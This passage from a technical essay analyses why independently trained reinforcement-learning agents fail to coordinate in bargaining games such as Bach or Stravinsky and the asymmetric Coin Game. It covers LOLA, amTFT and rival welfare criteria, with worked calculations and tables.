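With run one in the first seat and run two in the second, the demands add up to 10 + (*x*₁ − *x*₂). That is more than the pie, so both players get nothing. With the seats reversed, the demands add up to 10 − (*x*₁ − *x*₂), and the players reach a deal but leave the difference unclaimed. Exactly one of the two seatings fails, so half of all cross-play pairings break down, whether the runs settled on 9 and 1 or on 5.01 and 4.99.

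If each pair of runs is tested in both seatings, the breakdown rate is one half for any two runs that differ. If each pair meets in only one seating, as when one company always supplies the buyer and another the seller, the rate is still one half provided that both runs draw their divisions independently from the same continuous distribution, because each draw is equally likely to be the larger. If the companies' training methods favour different divisions, the rate can be anywhere from zero to one.

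The spread of the distribution affects only the surplus that goes unclaimed. The two seatings have 20 units at stake between them. The failed one wastes 10 and the successful one wastes the gap between *x*₁ and *x*₂, so the average waste is

½ + (average gap ÷ 20)

If each run settles independently on a point drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, two runs differ by 10/3 on average and waste two thirds of the pie. If every run settles between 4.5 and 5.5, the average gap falls to a third of a unit, but the waste is still 52 per cent. Making the runs more alike helps little because the deal fails whether a demand is too high by a hundredth of a unit or by five units.

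The losses are this severe because the example assumes that each run divides the pie exactly. If the runs still settle between 4.5 and 5.5 but every agent asks for a quarter of a unit less than its share, breakdowns fall from 50 to 12.5 per cent of pairings, and cross-play waste falls from 52 to 18 per cent. In self-play, the agents then leave 5 per cent of the pie unclaimed. Self-play tends to remove this margin, because an agent can safely claim the last fraction of a unit when its partner's demand is perfectly predictable. If the partner kept behaving somewhat randomly, the agent would have a reason to keep a margin.

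The calculation also assumes a single round between policies that cannot adjust, and that no two runs settle on exactly the same division. The last assumption matters most in practice, because people and machines may both favor round numbers. Suppose a share *p* of runs choose exactly 5 and 5 while the rest choose uniformly at random. Two runs then match with probability *p*², and half of the remaining pairings break down.

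| Runs that choose an equal split | Pairings that break down | Average share of the pie wasted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 67% |
| Half | 37.5% | 48% |
| 90 per cent | 9.5% | 12% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

An equal split helps much only if a large majority of runs choose it. When half of the runs do, only a quarter of the pairings consist of two such runs. Restricting demands to whole numbers helps even less. If runs choose evenly among the nine divisions from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1, 44 per cent of pairings break down. Breakdowns would be rarer if many runs had a reason to pick the same division, but the self-play reward provides no such reason when agents know their seats.

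### Learning with opponent-learning awareness

The main experimental evidence on these conventions in a bargaining problem comes from agents trained with LOLA. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) introduced this method, which changes each agent's policy update rule to help self-interested learners cooperate.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two players' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be the players' expected total rewards. A naive learner moves its own numbers in the direction that raises its own reward fastest, as if the partner's policy were going to stay the same:

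θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇θ₁V₁

Here ∇θ₁V₁ is that direction, called the gradient, and δ is the size of the step. A LOLA learner instead asks what its reward will be after the partner has taken one naive learning step of its own, of size η. This adds a second term:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇θ₁V₁ + δη (∇θ₂V₁)ᵀ ∇θ₁∇θ₂V₂

The factor ∇θ₁∇θ₂V₂ measures how a change in the first player's policy would alter the partner's next update, and ∇θ₂V₁ measures how much the first player would gain from each possible change in the partner's policy. Their product pushes the first player towards policies that will lead the partner to learn something useful to the first player.

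If the first player in a Prisoner's Dilemma becomes more likely to cooperate after its partner has cooperated, cooperating earns the partner more reward. The partner's next update then makes it cooperate more, which benefits the first player. Unlike a naive learner, a LOLA learner takes that benefit into account, so it can discover tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move.

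Foerster and colleagues compared LOLA agents with naive learners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gave each player −1 a round and mutual defection −2. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat 81.0 per cent of the time and averaged −1.06. Naive learners did so 20.8 per cent of the time and averaged −1.98. The agents in this comparison had trained together.

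LOLA does not guarantee agreement even then. Each learner treats the other as naive, which is wrong when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes this behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent assumes it can shape its partner's learning without adapting in return. In *The Danger Of Arrogance* (2024), Levi, Lu and colleagues demonstrated the problem in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who goes straight receives 1 if the other swerves, but both LOLA agents went straight and received −100 each. Chicken, like Bach or Stravinsky, has equilibria that the players rank differently.

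A LOLA agent takes its partner's learning into account only during training, when it uses the partner's policy parameters, or an estimate of them, to compute the extra term in its update. Its action probabilities are fixed after training, so it cannot adjust them to shape a new partner's learning.

### Forty runs of Bach or Stravinsky

In their working draft, Stastny and colleagues applied LOLA to the repeated asymmetric game in which the players receive 4 and 1 if they meet at B, and 2 each if they meet at S. They used the exact version of LOLA, which calculates expected rewards by formula instead of estimating them from sampled games. The policies again responded only to the previous round's moves. After 40 training runs, they drew 40 cross-play pairs at random from the 1,560 available.

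Nearly all of the self-play results were close to (4, 1), (3, 1.5) or (2, 2), which are the payoffs from always choosing B, alternating, and always choosing S, respectively. One would expect such regular patterns from agents that remember only one round, because a more complex rotation, such as two rounds of B for every one of S, requires a longer memory.

The average payoffs can be turned into a measure of how often the players chose the same concert. Let *b* be the share of rounds in which they met at B and *s* the share in which they met at S. The first player's average is then V₁ = 4*b* + 2*s* and the second's is V₂ = *b* + 2*s*. Adding the first to twice the second gives 6*b* + 6*s*, so

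share of rounds coordinated = (V₁ + 2V₂) ÷ 6

Unlike the wasted-surplus rate, this share does not depend on whether B or S counts as the better outcome. V₁ − V₂ = 3*b*, so the same two averages also show where the players met.

| | First player | Second player | Met at B | Met at S | Failed to meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 2.69 | 1.34 | 45% | 44.5% | 10.5% |
| Cross-play | 1.30 | 0.70 | 20% | 25% | 55% |

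Coordination fell from about 90 per cent of rounds to 45 per cent. If each agent had ignored its new partner and replayed its moves from self-play, agents from unrelated runs would have matched about half the time by chance, because both seats chose B in roughly half of the self-play rounds. What the agents had learned about responding to each other therefore did not help them with new partners. It may have done slight harm, although with only 40 pairs the five-point gap could easily be luck.

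Stastny and colleagues suggest that LOLA produces strategies like tit-for-tat, which punish departures from one particular pattern, so that agents from separate runs end up punishing each other. This is plausible, but the averages don't establish it. Two agents that each randomized to hold the other to its minimum payoff would match in 44 per cent of rounds, and two agents that followed unrelated routines that involved no punishment would match in about 50. The observed 45 per cent is compatible with either. One would have to look at what the policies do after a mismatch to tell the two apart.

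The same algorithm did much better in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which served as the control. In the published version of the study, Stastny and colleagues report that every cross-play pair cooperated. Agents from different runs may well have learned different punishments there too, but if both start by cooperating and continue as long as the other does, they never use those punishments. In Bach or Stravinsky, two agents with different conventions are in a situation unfamiliar to both as soon as those conventions require different moves. The control result makes it unlikely that LOLA policies are simply too fragile to play with any agent they did not train with.

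The LOLA control does not show that social dilemmas are safe from cross-play failure in general. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) paired agents produced by different methods in a grid game built on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Shaper and M-FOS agents each scored about 16 when both agents used the same method. When the two methods were paired with each other, the Shaper agent scored 7.32 and the M-FOS agent 5.08. These agents had all trained against naive learners rather than each other, and they differed in method as well as seed, so the result is not directly comparable with the LOLA control. Still, agents from different sources can lose more than half of their reward in a game with one obvious way to cooperate, at least when cooperating takes a long sequence of moves.

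Stastny and colleagues chose the training settings for their LOLA experiment that gave the best self-play results, which may have made cross-play worse than necessary. Forkel and colleagues found that in Hanabi, this method can favour settings that produce agents that do very badly with partners they did not train with. No one has reported whether other settings would narrow the gap between self-play and cross-play in Bach or Stravinsky.

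### Whether the runs disagree about fairness

Each of the three self-play patterns is the best outcome under one of the welfare functions compared earlier. Always B maximises the sum of the payoffs, alternating maximises their product, and always S maximises the smaller payoff. These matches need not mean that the agents learned principles of fairness. Stastny and colleagues sorted the LOLA runs afterwards by the welfare function that each one "implicitly" optimised, to compare pairs with the same function and pairs with different ones.

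The term "normative disagreement" describes how the agents behaved but not why. The study defines it as requiring agents trained on inconsistent welfare functions, but the LOLA update contains V₁ and V₂ and no welfare function. All 40 runs had the same objective, and only chance determined whether a run settled on B or S. Any run that coordinated would have appeared to follow a well-known welfare function, because the game has only three simple efficient patterns for agents with such short memories, and each is the optimum of one such function.

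Whether an agent insists on B by accident or on principle matters a good deal to the principals, though it may not matter to a partner that loses 2 points a round either way. If the convention came from the seed, neither principal has a standard to defend, and they could prevent the clash by agreeing on a pattern before training. They might still argue about which one, because the first player earns twice as much at B as at S. But that argument would be about money, and a principal whose agent happened to learn the less profitable pattern would gladly replace it.

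Agreeing on a standard of fairness does not always settle which convention to follow. Levi and colleagues point out that in the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, both ways of meeting leave the worse-off player with the same payoff. Even if two principals both told their agents to protect the worse-off player, the agents could still break the tie differently and fail to meet.

Stastny and colleagues also ran LOLA in their asymmetric Coin Game, a grid game that combines a temptation to defect with a dispute over shares. Most runs settled close to the egalitarian outcome. They divided the runs into "egalitarian" and "utilitarian" groups for comparison, but the differences were small, and pairs from different groups did only slightly worse than pairs from the same group. How much training runs differ therefore depends on the game, and when they differ little, separately trained agents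 have little to disagree about.

### Repetitions since 2021

No independent group appears to have repeated the LOLA experiment since 2021, so the central figures rest on one team's 40 runs and 40 sampled pairs in one small game, with no published margin of error for the averages. Several later studies use a similar design but change an essential part of it.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test environments, includes a version of Bach or Stravinsky in which agents move around and gather resources that stand for the two choices. It pairs the agent under test with unfamiliar bots. Some always pick one option, some always pick the other, and some switch between the two every couple of rounds, which are the same three patterns that LOLA found. Because the designers trained the bots to follow these patterns, the test measures how an agent copes with a given convention, not how often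 separate runs arrive at different ones.

Research on shaping a partner's learning still mostly uses agents that learn together. Levi and colleagues proposed a method for agents to choose their own welfare functions from experience, and tested it in self-play and against naive learners. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extended opponent shaping to language models and evaluated jointly trained pairs over five seeds. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), language-model agents played repeated Bach or Stravinsky without knowing the payoffs in advance, and agents using the best method followed an equilibrium in 78.6 per cent of the rounds near the end. Those agents were still learning about the game as they played, which the frozen LOLA policies could not do.

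*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), the most recent related study, also pairs independently produced policies, but in fully cooperative games. AI coding agents wrote policies for Hanabi and Yokai in separate runs, and each policy was scored with independently written partners in both seats. The instructions told the agents not to depend on a private convention that a partner running different code would not follow. Partners in these games share a single score, so a coding agent never has to accept a smaller share to match what it guesses its counterpart will write.

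## Normative disagreement: agents trained on rival ideas of a fair outcome

In the LOLA runs, the agents settled on one pattern or another by chance. A developer can instead choose a standard of fairness by training both policies in a run to maximise a welfare function. Different seeds should then lead to much the same outcome. But if another developer chooses a different welfare function, the two developers' agents will disagree about what is fair, whichever seeds are used.

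### Four criteria for dividing the gains

Bargaining theory offers several ways to pick one outcome from the many that players could agree on. In the table below, V₁ and V₂ are the players' payoffs, d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs at the disagreement point, and m₁ and m₂ are the most each could get without leaving the other worse off than at disagreement. The last column shows the outcome each method selects in repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, where both disagreement payoffs are zero.

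| Criterion | The outcome it selects | Payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Largest V₁ + V₂ | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | Largest value of the smaller gain, min(V₁ − d₁, V₂ − d₂) | 2, 2 |
| Nash | Largest (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂) | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | The Pareto-optimal outcome where (V₁ − d₁) ÷ (m₁ − d₁) = (V₂ − d₂) ÷ (m₂ − d₂) | 3, 1.5 |

The first three choices are always B, always S and taking turns. The Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion gives each player the same fraction of its highest possible payoff, which is 4 for one player and 2 for the other. Taking turns gives both players three quarters of that payoff. A Nash principal and a Kalai-Smorodinsky principal would therefore agree on taking turns in this game.

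Two principals who both use the egalitarian criterion might still disagree, because its answer depends on the disagreement point, which is what each player gets if they fail to agree. The egalitarian answer is (2, 2) if both would get nothing. One principal might instead use what each player can guarantee itself by randomizing, which is 1.33 for the first player and 0.67 for the second. Equal gains over that baseline require the players to meet at B in two rounds out of nine, for payoffs of 2.44 and 1.78. The other three criteria give the same answer with either baseline.

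All four criteria select Pareto-optimal outcomes, and all are impartial, which means that relabelling the players makes no difference. Three further axioms separate them.

| Axiom | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance to affine transformations: changing the scale or zero point of a player's payoffs does not affect the choice | No | No | Yes | Yes |
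| Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing outcomes that were not the choice does not affect it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resource monotonicity: new possibilities never leave a player worse off | No | Yes | No | Only in a restricted form |

When the feasible payoffs form a convex set, as they do if players can mix outcomes freely, only the Nash criterion satisfies Pareto-optimality, impartiality, and the first two axioms in the table.

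A small change to Bach or Stravinsky illustrates independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a new rule lets the players meet at B in at most half of the rounds, they can still alternate, so the Nash choice stays at (3, 1.5). But the first player's best possible payoff falls from 4 to 3, which moves the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice to (2.57, 1.71). The rule removes only outcomes that neither criterion had selected, yet the two principals, who agreed in the original game, now want different outcomes.

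Monotonicity is just as contentious. If the players could meet only at S, all four criteria would select (2, 2). Adding B as an option lowers the second player's payoff to 1.5 under Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky and to 1 under the utilitarian criterion. Only the egalitarian criterion leaves it at 2. Stastny and colleagues list Kalai-Smorodinsky as satisfying this axiom in full, but the example shows that it does not. It satisfies a weaker version that applies when the added options leave each player's best possible payoff unchanged.

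No criterion has all of these properties, so a principal can't settle the matter by pointing to the axioms. There is also no accepted human standard to copy. Stastny and colleagues say in their working draft that the experimental evidence about which welfare functions people prefer is inconclusive.

### Sharing a pie with a risk-averse player

Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions choose different divisions without any special rule. Two players divide a pie of size 1, and neither gets anything if they disagree. The first is risk-neutral, so its utility equals its share, *x*. The second is risk-averse, and its utility is the square root of its share, √(1 − *x*). The second player therefore prefers half of the pie for certain (utility 0.71) to a coin flip for the whole pie (expected utility 0.5).

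The Nash criterion maximises *x*√(1 − *x*). Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(1 − *x*) = *x*, so the first player gets two thirds. Each player's highest possible utility is 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion requires the two utilities to be equal. Then *x* = √(1 − *x*), or *x*² + *x* − 1 = 0, and the first player gets 0.618. The egalitarian criterion gives the same answer here. The utilitarian criterion maximises *x* + √(1 − *x*) and gives the first player 0.75.

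| Criterion | First player's share | Second player's share |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky or egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.382 |

Suppose each player demands the share that its own criterion assigns to it. If the first player holds the Nash criterion and the second holds Kalai-Smorodinsky, they demand 0.667 and 0.382. These demands total 1.049, about a twentieth more than the whole pie, so the talks fail and neither player gets any of it. If they swap criteria, they demand 0.618 and 0.333. They reach a deal but leave 0.049 unclaimed.

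Both players can do the whole calculation for either criterion, so misunderstanding is not the cause. Baumann (2022) uses the same two criteria in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* to argue that agents with different notions of fairness can fail to cooperate even if everyone's payoffs are completely transparent.

Garrido-Merchán mistakenly attributes the difference between the two solutions to scale, writing that Kalai-Smorodinsky gives up the Nash criterion's invariance to how each player measures its utility. If we multiply the second player's utility by 10, the best utility it can get also rises tenfold, so the players still get equal fractions of their best utilities with the same shares as before. The utilitarian and egalitarian criteria do depend on scale. The utilitarian criterion now gives the whole pie to the second player, who appears to gain more from it, while the egalitarian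 criterion gives 99 per cent to the first player, who appears worse off.

One could try to avoid the choice by asking what rational bargainers would do. Garrido-Merchán also analyzes a model in which two players with linear utilities take turns proposing a split of the pie, and each rejection multiplies the pie's value by a factor δ. A player who rejects an offer becomes the next proposer, so the current proposer must offer that player δ times a proposer's share. If that share is σ, then σ = 1 − δσ, which gives σ = 1 ÷ (1 + δ). The proposer keeps 0.667 of the pie when δ = 0.5 and 0.5025 when δ = 0.99. As the players become more patient and δ approaches 1, the split approaches the Nash solution.

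This gives the Nash criterion a claim to be the natural default, but the claim rests on bargaining power. A principal who thinks risk-averse people deserve protection will hardly be persuaded by learning that hard bargaining would leave those people with less. And when policies make simultaneous demands, there is no sequence of offers in which patience could affect the outcome.

### What counts as normative disagreement

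Stastny and colleagues say that normative disagreement occurs when agents were "independently-trained according to inconsistent welfare functions". "Inconsistent" has to mean more than "different", because different welfare functions can select the same outcome. Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky do so in Bach or Stravinsky, and every criterion in the table selects mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Whether two welfare functions are inconsistent therefore depends on the game, and principals may not discover that theirs are inconsistent until their agents meet in a game where the functions select different outcomes.

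The study suggests that such disagreement comes in degrees and gives, as an example of a measure, the difference between the highest attainable utilitarian welfare and the highest attainable egalitarian welfare. This measure fails because the difference can be just as large when the two criteria agree. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the two maxima are 5 and 2, a difference of 3. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each player 3 for mutual cooperation, they are 6 and 3, which is also a difference of 3, although the criteria agree completely. A more informative measure is how well the best outcome under each criterion scores on the other. In Bach or Stravinsky, the egalitarian choice achieves 80 per cent of the best total, while the utilitarian choice achieves only half of the best minimum. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both figures are 100 per cent.

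The welfare functions also have to be defensible as fair, and requiring them to be impartial rules out some outcomes. Stastny and colleagues describe a version of Bach or Stravinsky in which one meeting gives the two players 15 and 10, and the other gives them 1 and 11. They argue that insisting on the second meeting would be unreasonable because no impartial welfare function favours it. An impartial function assigns the same value to (1, 11) and (11, 1), and both players do better with (15, 10) than with (11, 1).

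The argument's weak point is that swapping payoffs between players assumes a common scale. If we divide all of the first player's payoffs by 15, which doesn't change the choices it faces, the totals become 11 for the first meeting and 11.07 for the second, so the supposedly unreasonable demand becomes the utilitarian one. Impartiality can therefore rule out greedy demands only once the parties have agreed on a common scale.

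The study's definition of normative disagreement requires an explicit principle to be present in training, but the agent need not be able to state or represent it. The principal writes a welfare function into the reward, and the resulting policy may consist only of habits that happen to maximise it. Stastny and colleagues define a norm more loosely, as a set of complying policies, a rule for detecting deviations and a policy for punishing them. One of their examples is to always play B and to respond to any deviation by playing B again. A LOLA run can learn that norm, so LOLA agents can follow incompatible norms without meeting the study's definition of normative disagreement.

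A principled agent and a greedy one can behave identically in a single seat. A first player who insists on B may be a utilitarian or may simply want 4 points instead of 2. Moving the agent to the other seat can tell them apart, because a utilitarian still wants B and accepts 1 point, while a greedy agent now wants S. The 0.049 lost from the pie is another sign of principle, since two greedy players would have claimed it. The distinction is less clear for principals than for their agents. A company that knows its agent will always sit in the first seat can choose the utilitarian criterion because it favors that seat, and still defend the choice with good arguments.

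When two agents fail to agree because their welfare functions differ, retraining either one reproduces the failure. Retraining may fix a failure caused by arbitrary conventions that depend on the seed, though it may also create a new one. Normative disagreement should therefore appear in a cross-play matrix as blocks, where runs agree if they share a welfare function and fail if they do not. Seeds can still split a block if the shared function has several optima.

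### How approximate Markov tit-for-tat works

Testing for such blocks requires a learning method that accepts a welfare function as an input. Stastny and colleagues adapted one from *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017). Tit-for-tat works in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each move is clearly cooperation or defection. In a game where cooperating takes a long series of moves, an agent needs another way to tell whether its partner is cheating. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT, does this by tracking how much the partner has gained.

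1. Before deployment, the agent learns two policies. The cooperative policy comes from training both players to maximise their combined reward. The punishment policy comes from training each player to maximise only its own.
2. During play, the agent starts with the cooperative policy. After each of the partner's moves, it estimates how much more the partner gained than it would have from the move that the cooperative policy recommends. This difference is the debit, and the agent adds it to a running balance.
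3. If the balance exceeds a threshold, the agent calculates how many turns of punishment would cost the partner more than it gained.
4. The agent plays the punishment policy for that many turns, clears the balance and goes back to cooperating.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, a partner that defects once gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In each round of mutual defection, it gets 2 less than it would from mutual cooperation. One round of punishment would therefore only cancel the gain, so the agent punishes for two. In larger games, the agent estimates these gains and losses with rollouts, which are simulated continuations of the game from the current position.

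Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that cooperative policies are exchangeable, so that one player's cooperative policy works with any cooperative policy its partner may have learned. They also set aside the question of how the players should split the gains. These assumptions are reasonable for the social dilemmas they studied, but they exclude the difficulty in bargaining, which is that players may learn cooperative policies that split the gains in incompatible ways.

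Stastny and colleagues built a version, amTFT(*w*), that trains the cooperative policy on any welfare function *w*. They also replaced the selfish policy used for punishment with one that minimises the partner's reward. They stopped using rollouts to calculate the debit because long simulations made the estimate so noisy that agents detected defections that had not happened. Their agents instead compare the partner's actual immediate reward with its reward from the simulated cooperative move. This requires an agent to know its partner's reward function in training and after deployment.

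For the welfare functions, they used the utilitarian sum and an inequity-averse function, which subtracts a penalty from the sum:

w(π) = V₁(π) + V₂(π) − β × E|e₁ − e₂|

Here e₁ and e₂ are running totals of the players' rewards in which older rewards count for less, E denotes the average over possible courses of play, and β sets how heavily inequality is penalised. Ignoring the smoothing, a round at B scores 5 − 3β and a round at S scores 4, so S becomes the better choice once β exceeds one third. The function is not one of the four classical criteria, although maximising it with a large enough penalty leads to the egalitarian choice in this game. In the working draft, Stastny and colleagues explain that they chose these two functions largely because standard reinforcement learning can maximise them directly, not because either has a special moral appeal.

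### Rival norms in Bach or Stravinsky

The working draft reports amTFT results for repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, averaged over 40 training runs with episodes of 100 rounds. All standard errors were below 0.01.

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Inequity-averse, same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Utilitarian, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
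| Inequity-averse, different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One utilitarian, one inequity-averse | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When agents shared a norm, changing partners made almost no difference. The utilitarian payoffs imply that agents from different runs still met in about 97 per cent of rounds, compared with 45 per cent for LOLA agents in the same game. Agents with rival norms never met, and would have done better by each choosing at random.

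The result was the same whichever player held which norm. When the first player is utilitarian and the second inequity-averse, each goes to the concert that pays it more, and the clash looks like ordinary greed. When they swap norms, the first player goes to S to benefit the second, and the second goes to B to raise the total. Each is trying to accept the smaller payoff and both still get nothing, so complete failure doesn't require selfishness.

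The failure doesn't require punishment either. Suppose a utilitarian in the first seat plays B and its partner plays S. The partner receives 0 instead of the 1 it would have received from the cooperative move, so its debit is −1. Since the balance never rises, the utilitarian never classifies the partner as a defector and keeps playing B. Stastny and colleagues correctly conclude that amTFT has no suitable response to a partner with another norm in this game. Mistaking the partner for a defector would not have helped, because the harshest thing a first player can do to a second is also to play B.

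The zero was almost inevitable, because one policy had learned to play B, the other had learned to play S, and neither had ever needed to do anything else. The results for the shared norms are more informative, since they show that an explicit objective can bring separately trained agents to the same outcome.

Those results also depend on which training runs the researchers kept. In an appendix to the published study, Stastny and colleagues say that utilitarian training runs in this game "sometimes" produced the egalitarian outcome in self-play, and that they discarded these policies. Filtering on self-play is reasonable, but here it makes agents with the same objective look more compatible and agents with different objectives look less so. If a tenth of the utilitarian runs had learned S and remained in the sample, two utilitarian agents would have met only 82 per cent of the time, and a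 utilitarian would have met an inequity-averse agent 10 per cent of the time. The discarded runs also show that an agent does not always act on its stated objective.

### The asymmetric bargaining Coin Game

Stastny and colleagues designed a second game to test whether the failure also occurs in a richer setting. It builds on the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a grid and pick up red and blue coins. A player scores 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 and the combined score falls by 1. Their combined score is highest when each collects only its own colour.

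In the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, a Cooperation coin and a Disagreement coin appear at the same time, each either red or blue. The players can collect the Cooperation coin only by stepping on it simultaneously. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the Disagreement coin, and that player can do so alone. The players earn the largest total by always going for the Cooperation coin together, but one benefits more than the other. A welfare function that penalises inequality therefore favours letting the disadvantaged player occasionally take a Disagreement coin without retaliation.

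Each player can also punish its partner by refusing to step on Cooperation coins, which denies them to both players. Under perfect punishment, both end up with zero.

The published study reports NormalizedScores for every pairing of the two norms, on a scale where perfect punishment scores zero. The scores below assume that the rows of the published table represent the first seat.

| First seat | Second seat | Score |
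|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | 0.82 |
| Inequity-averse | Inequity-averse | 0.95 |
| Utilitarian | Inequity-averse | 0.12 |
| Inequity-averse | Utilitarian | 0.92 |

Agents with rival norms failed in both seatings of Bach or Stravinsky. Here they failed in one seating but did very well in the other, so the average of 0.52 does not reflect how they did in either.

The rules of the game suggest an explanation. If the advantaged player is utilitarian and the disadvantaged player is inequity-averse, the disadvantaged player occasionally takes a Disagreement coin. Its own norm allows this but the advantaged player's does not, so conflict begins. If they exchange norms, the advantaged player will tolerate some Disagreement coins, but its utilitarian partner never takes any. Both keep collecting Cooperation coins, and neither objects. As with the pie, the players' claims overlap under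 one assignment of norms, and a concession goes unused under the other. Here, however, the unused concession does not lower the players' total payoff, because they end up at the utilitarian optimum.

If that is right, the outcome depends on whether one agent does something the other's norm forbids. Bach or Stravinsky has no equivalent of an unused concession, because if both players give way, each goes alone to the concert the other prefers.

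The 0.92 is higher than the 0.82 for two utilitarians, so agents with rival norms can do better than agents that share one. This may be because imperfectly trained utilitarian agents sometimes stray from the optimum and punish each other for it, while an inequity-averse partner lets some of the same mistakes pass. But the table gives no margins of error, and a difference of 0.1 may be noise. The gap between 0.12 and all the other values is much less likely to be noise.

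### Mistaking another norm for defection

Inspecting the agents' behaviour in this game, Stastny and colleagues found that amTFT classifies some of a partner's moves as defection and punishes them, even when the partner is pursuing an impartial welfare function. Under the algorithm, when the inequity-averse player picks up a Disagreement coin, the utilitarian compares the reward from that move with what the partner would have received by heading for the Cooperation coin. The Disagreement coin gives its reward immediately, so the debit is positive. After a few such coins, the balance exceeds the threshold and the utilitarian starts punishing its partner.

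The punishment then achieves nothing. Tit-for-tat deters cheating by making it unprofitable, but the partner was not cheating, and its policy is fixed. Both agents are behaving exactly as their principals intended. When the utilitarian clears the balance and returns to cooperating, the partner takes the next Disagreement coin that its norm entitles it to, and the cycle begins again.

The fault lies in the debit, which measures whether the partner gained by departing from *one particular* cooperative policy. It cannot distinguish a partner that is defecting from one that is following a different cooperative policy. This distinction rarely matters in a social dilemma, where departing from the one cooperative outcome usually means defecting.

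*Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) describes a related method with the same limitation, an agent called L-TFT designed for partners that keep learning after deployment. At the end of each episode, the agent runs a statistical test comparing two models of its partner. In one, the partner is learning to maximise the sum of both players' rewards. The other is more flexible and is fitted to the partner's actual behaviour. If the flexible model fits clearly better, the agent treats its partner as uncooperative and punishes it for an episode. The test can detect that a partner isn't maximising the sum, but it can't distinguish a selfish partner from an egalitarian one.

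Clifton and Riché acknowledge that their approach relies on prior agreement. Principals need to settle on a welfare function, which serves as a coordination device, and on a class of algorithms for optimising it. Their experiments used the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, where no other welfare function seriously competes with the sum of payoffs. The agents reached the best joint payoffs in self-play. An opponent designed to exploit their test also cooperated, apparently because it had learned to anticipate punishment.

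Stastny and colleagues also show how bad the confusion can get in principle. Suppose two policies follow different norms, and each is given an extra rule to punish its partner forever if the partner ever makes a move its norm does not prescribe. Neither policy ever activates the rule with its training partner, so both remain optimal by their own standards, but both eventually activate it when they play each other. For repeated one-state games, under some technical conditions, the researchers prove that from then on neither player gets more than the lowest payoff its opponent could hold it to.

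In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the result is worse than that ceiling. The first player punishes by always playing B, which on its own would cap its partner at 1 a round. The second punishes by always playing S, which on its own would cap the first at 2. When both punish, their actions never match and both earn 0. The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training tends to find them.

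### Control games and what they rule out

Stastny and colleagues tested whether amTFT agents are bad at playing with strangers by training them on the same two welfare functions in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game. The same behaviour is optimal under both functions in these games, because mutual cooperation (in the Coin Game, each player collecting its own coins) gives the highest total and treats the players equally. Agents from different runs typically cooperated. Different training objectives were therefore not enough to cause a breakdown; the optimal behaviour also had to differ between them.

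The asymmetric Coin Game is harder to learn than a matrix game, but two results suggest that this difficulty does not explain the cross-play failures. Agents with shared norms scored 0.82 and 0.95, and cross-play losses were small in the LOLA runs of the same game. The LOLA result is weaker evidence, because the researchers discarded the runs in which neither agent became competent at picking up coins. In the runs they kept, agents with similar habits did well together, and large losses appeared only where training had produced agents that disagreed about fair shares.

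All of these experiments generously assume that each agent knows the other's rewards, but Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that principals may have reasons to misstate their preferences. In the pie example, if the risk-averse player passes itself off as risk-neutral, it gets half of the pie under the Nash criterion instead of a third. If both principals adopt the Nash criterion, but the first uses the second player's true preferences and the second trains its agent on the false ones, the agents demand 0.667 and 0.5 of the pie. Together these demands exceed the whole pie by more than the demands made under rival criteria did.

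## Overfitting to a training partner: pricing algorithms and Diplomacy

Two agents can aim for the same outcome and still do badly together. A policy learns from the situations that arise with its training partner. A new partner may move a little earlier, or make a mistake the old one never made, and create a situation the policy never had to learn to handle. A policy overfits to its training partner when it does well in the situations that partner produced but badly in others, even where it could have learned a good response without knowing anything about the new partner.

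### Failure with nothing to agree on

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) built a small game that isolates the problem. The first player sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights up a numbered bulb. The number is odd for one animal and even for the other, whichever button the player presses. The second player sees only the bulb and guesses the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10.

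The second player can always guess correctly by checking whether the number is odd or even, so the players don't need a code. But ten pairs trained by self-play failed when they swapped partners. Each first player relied on particular buttons, and its partner had not learned what the other bulbs meant. A second player trained with a first player that pressed buttons at random got perfect scores with every partner.

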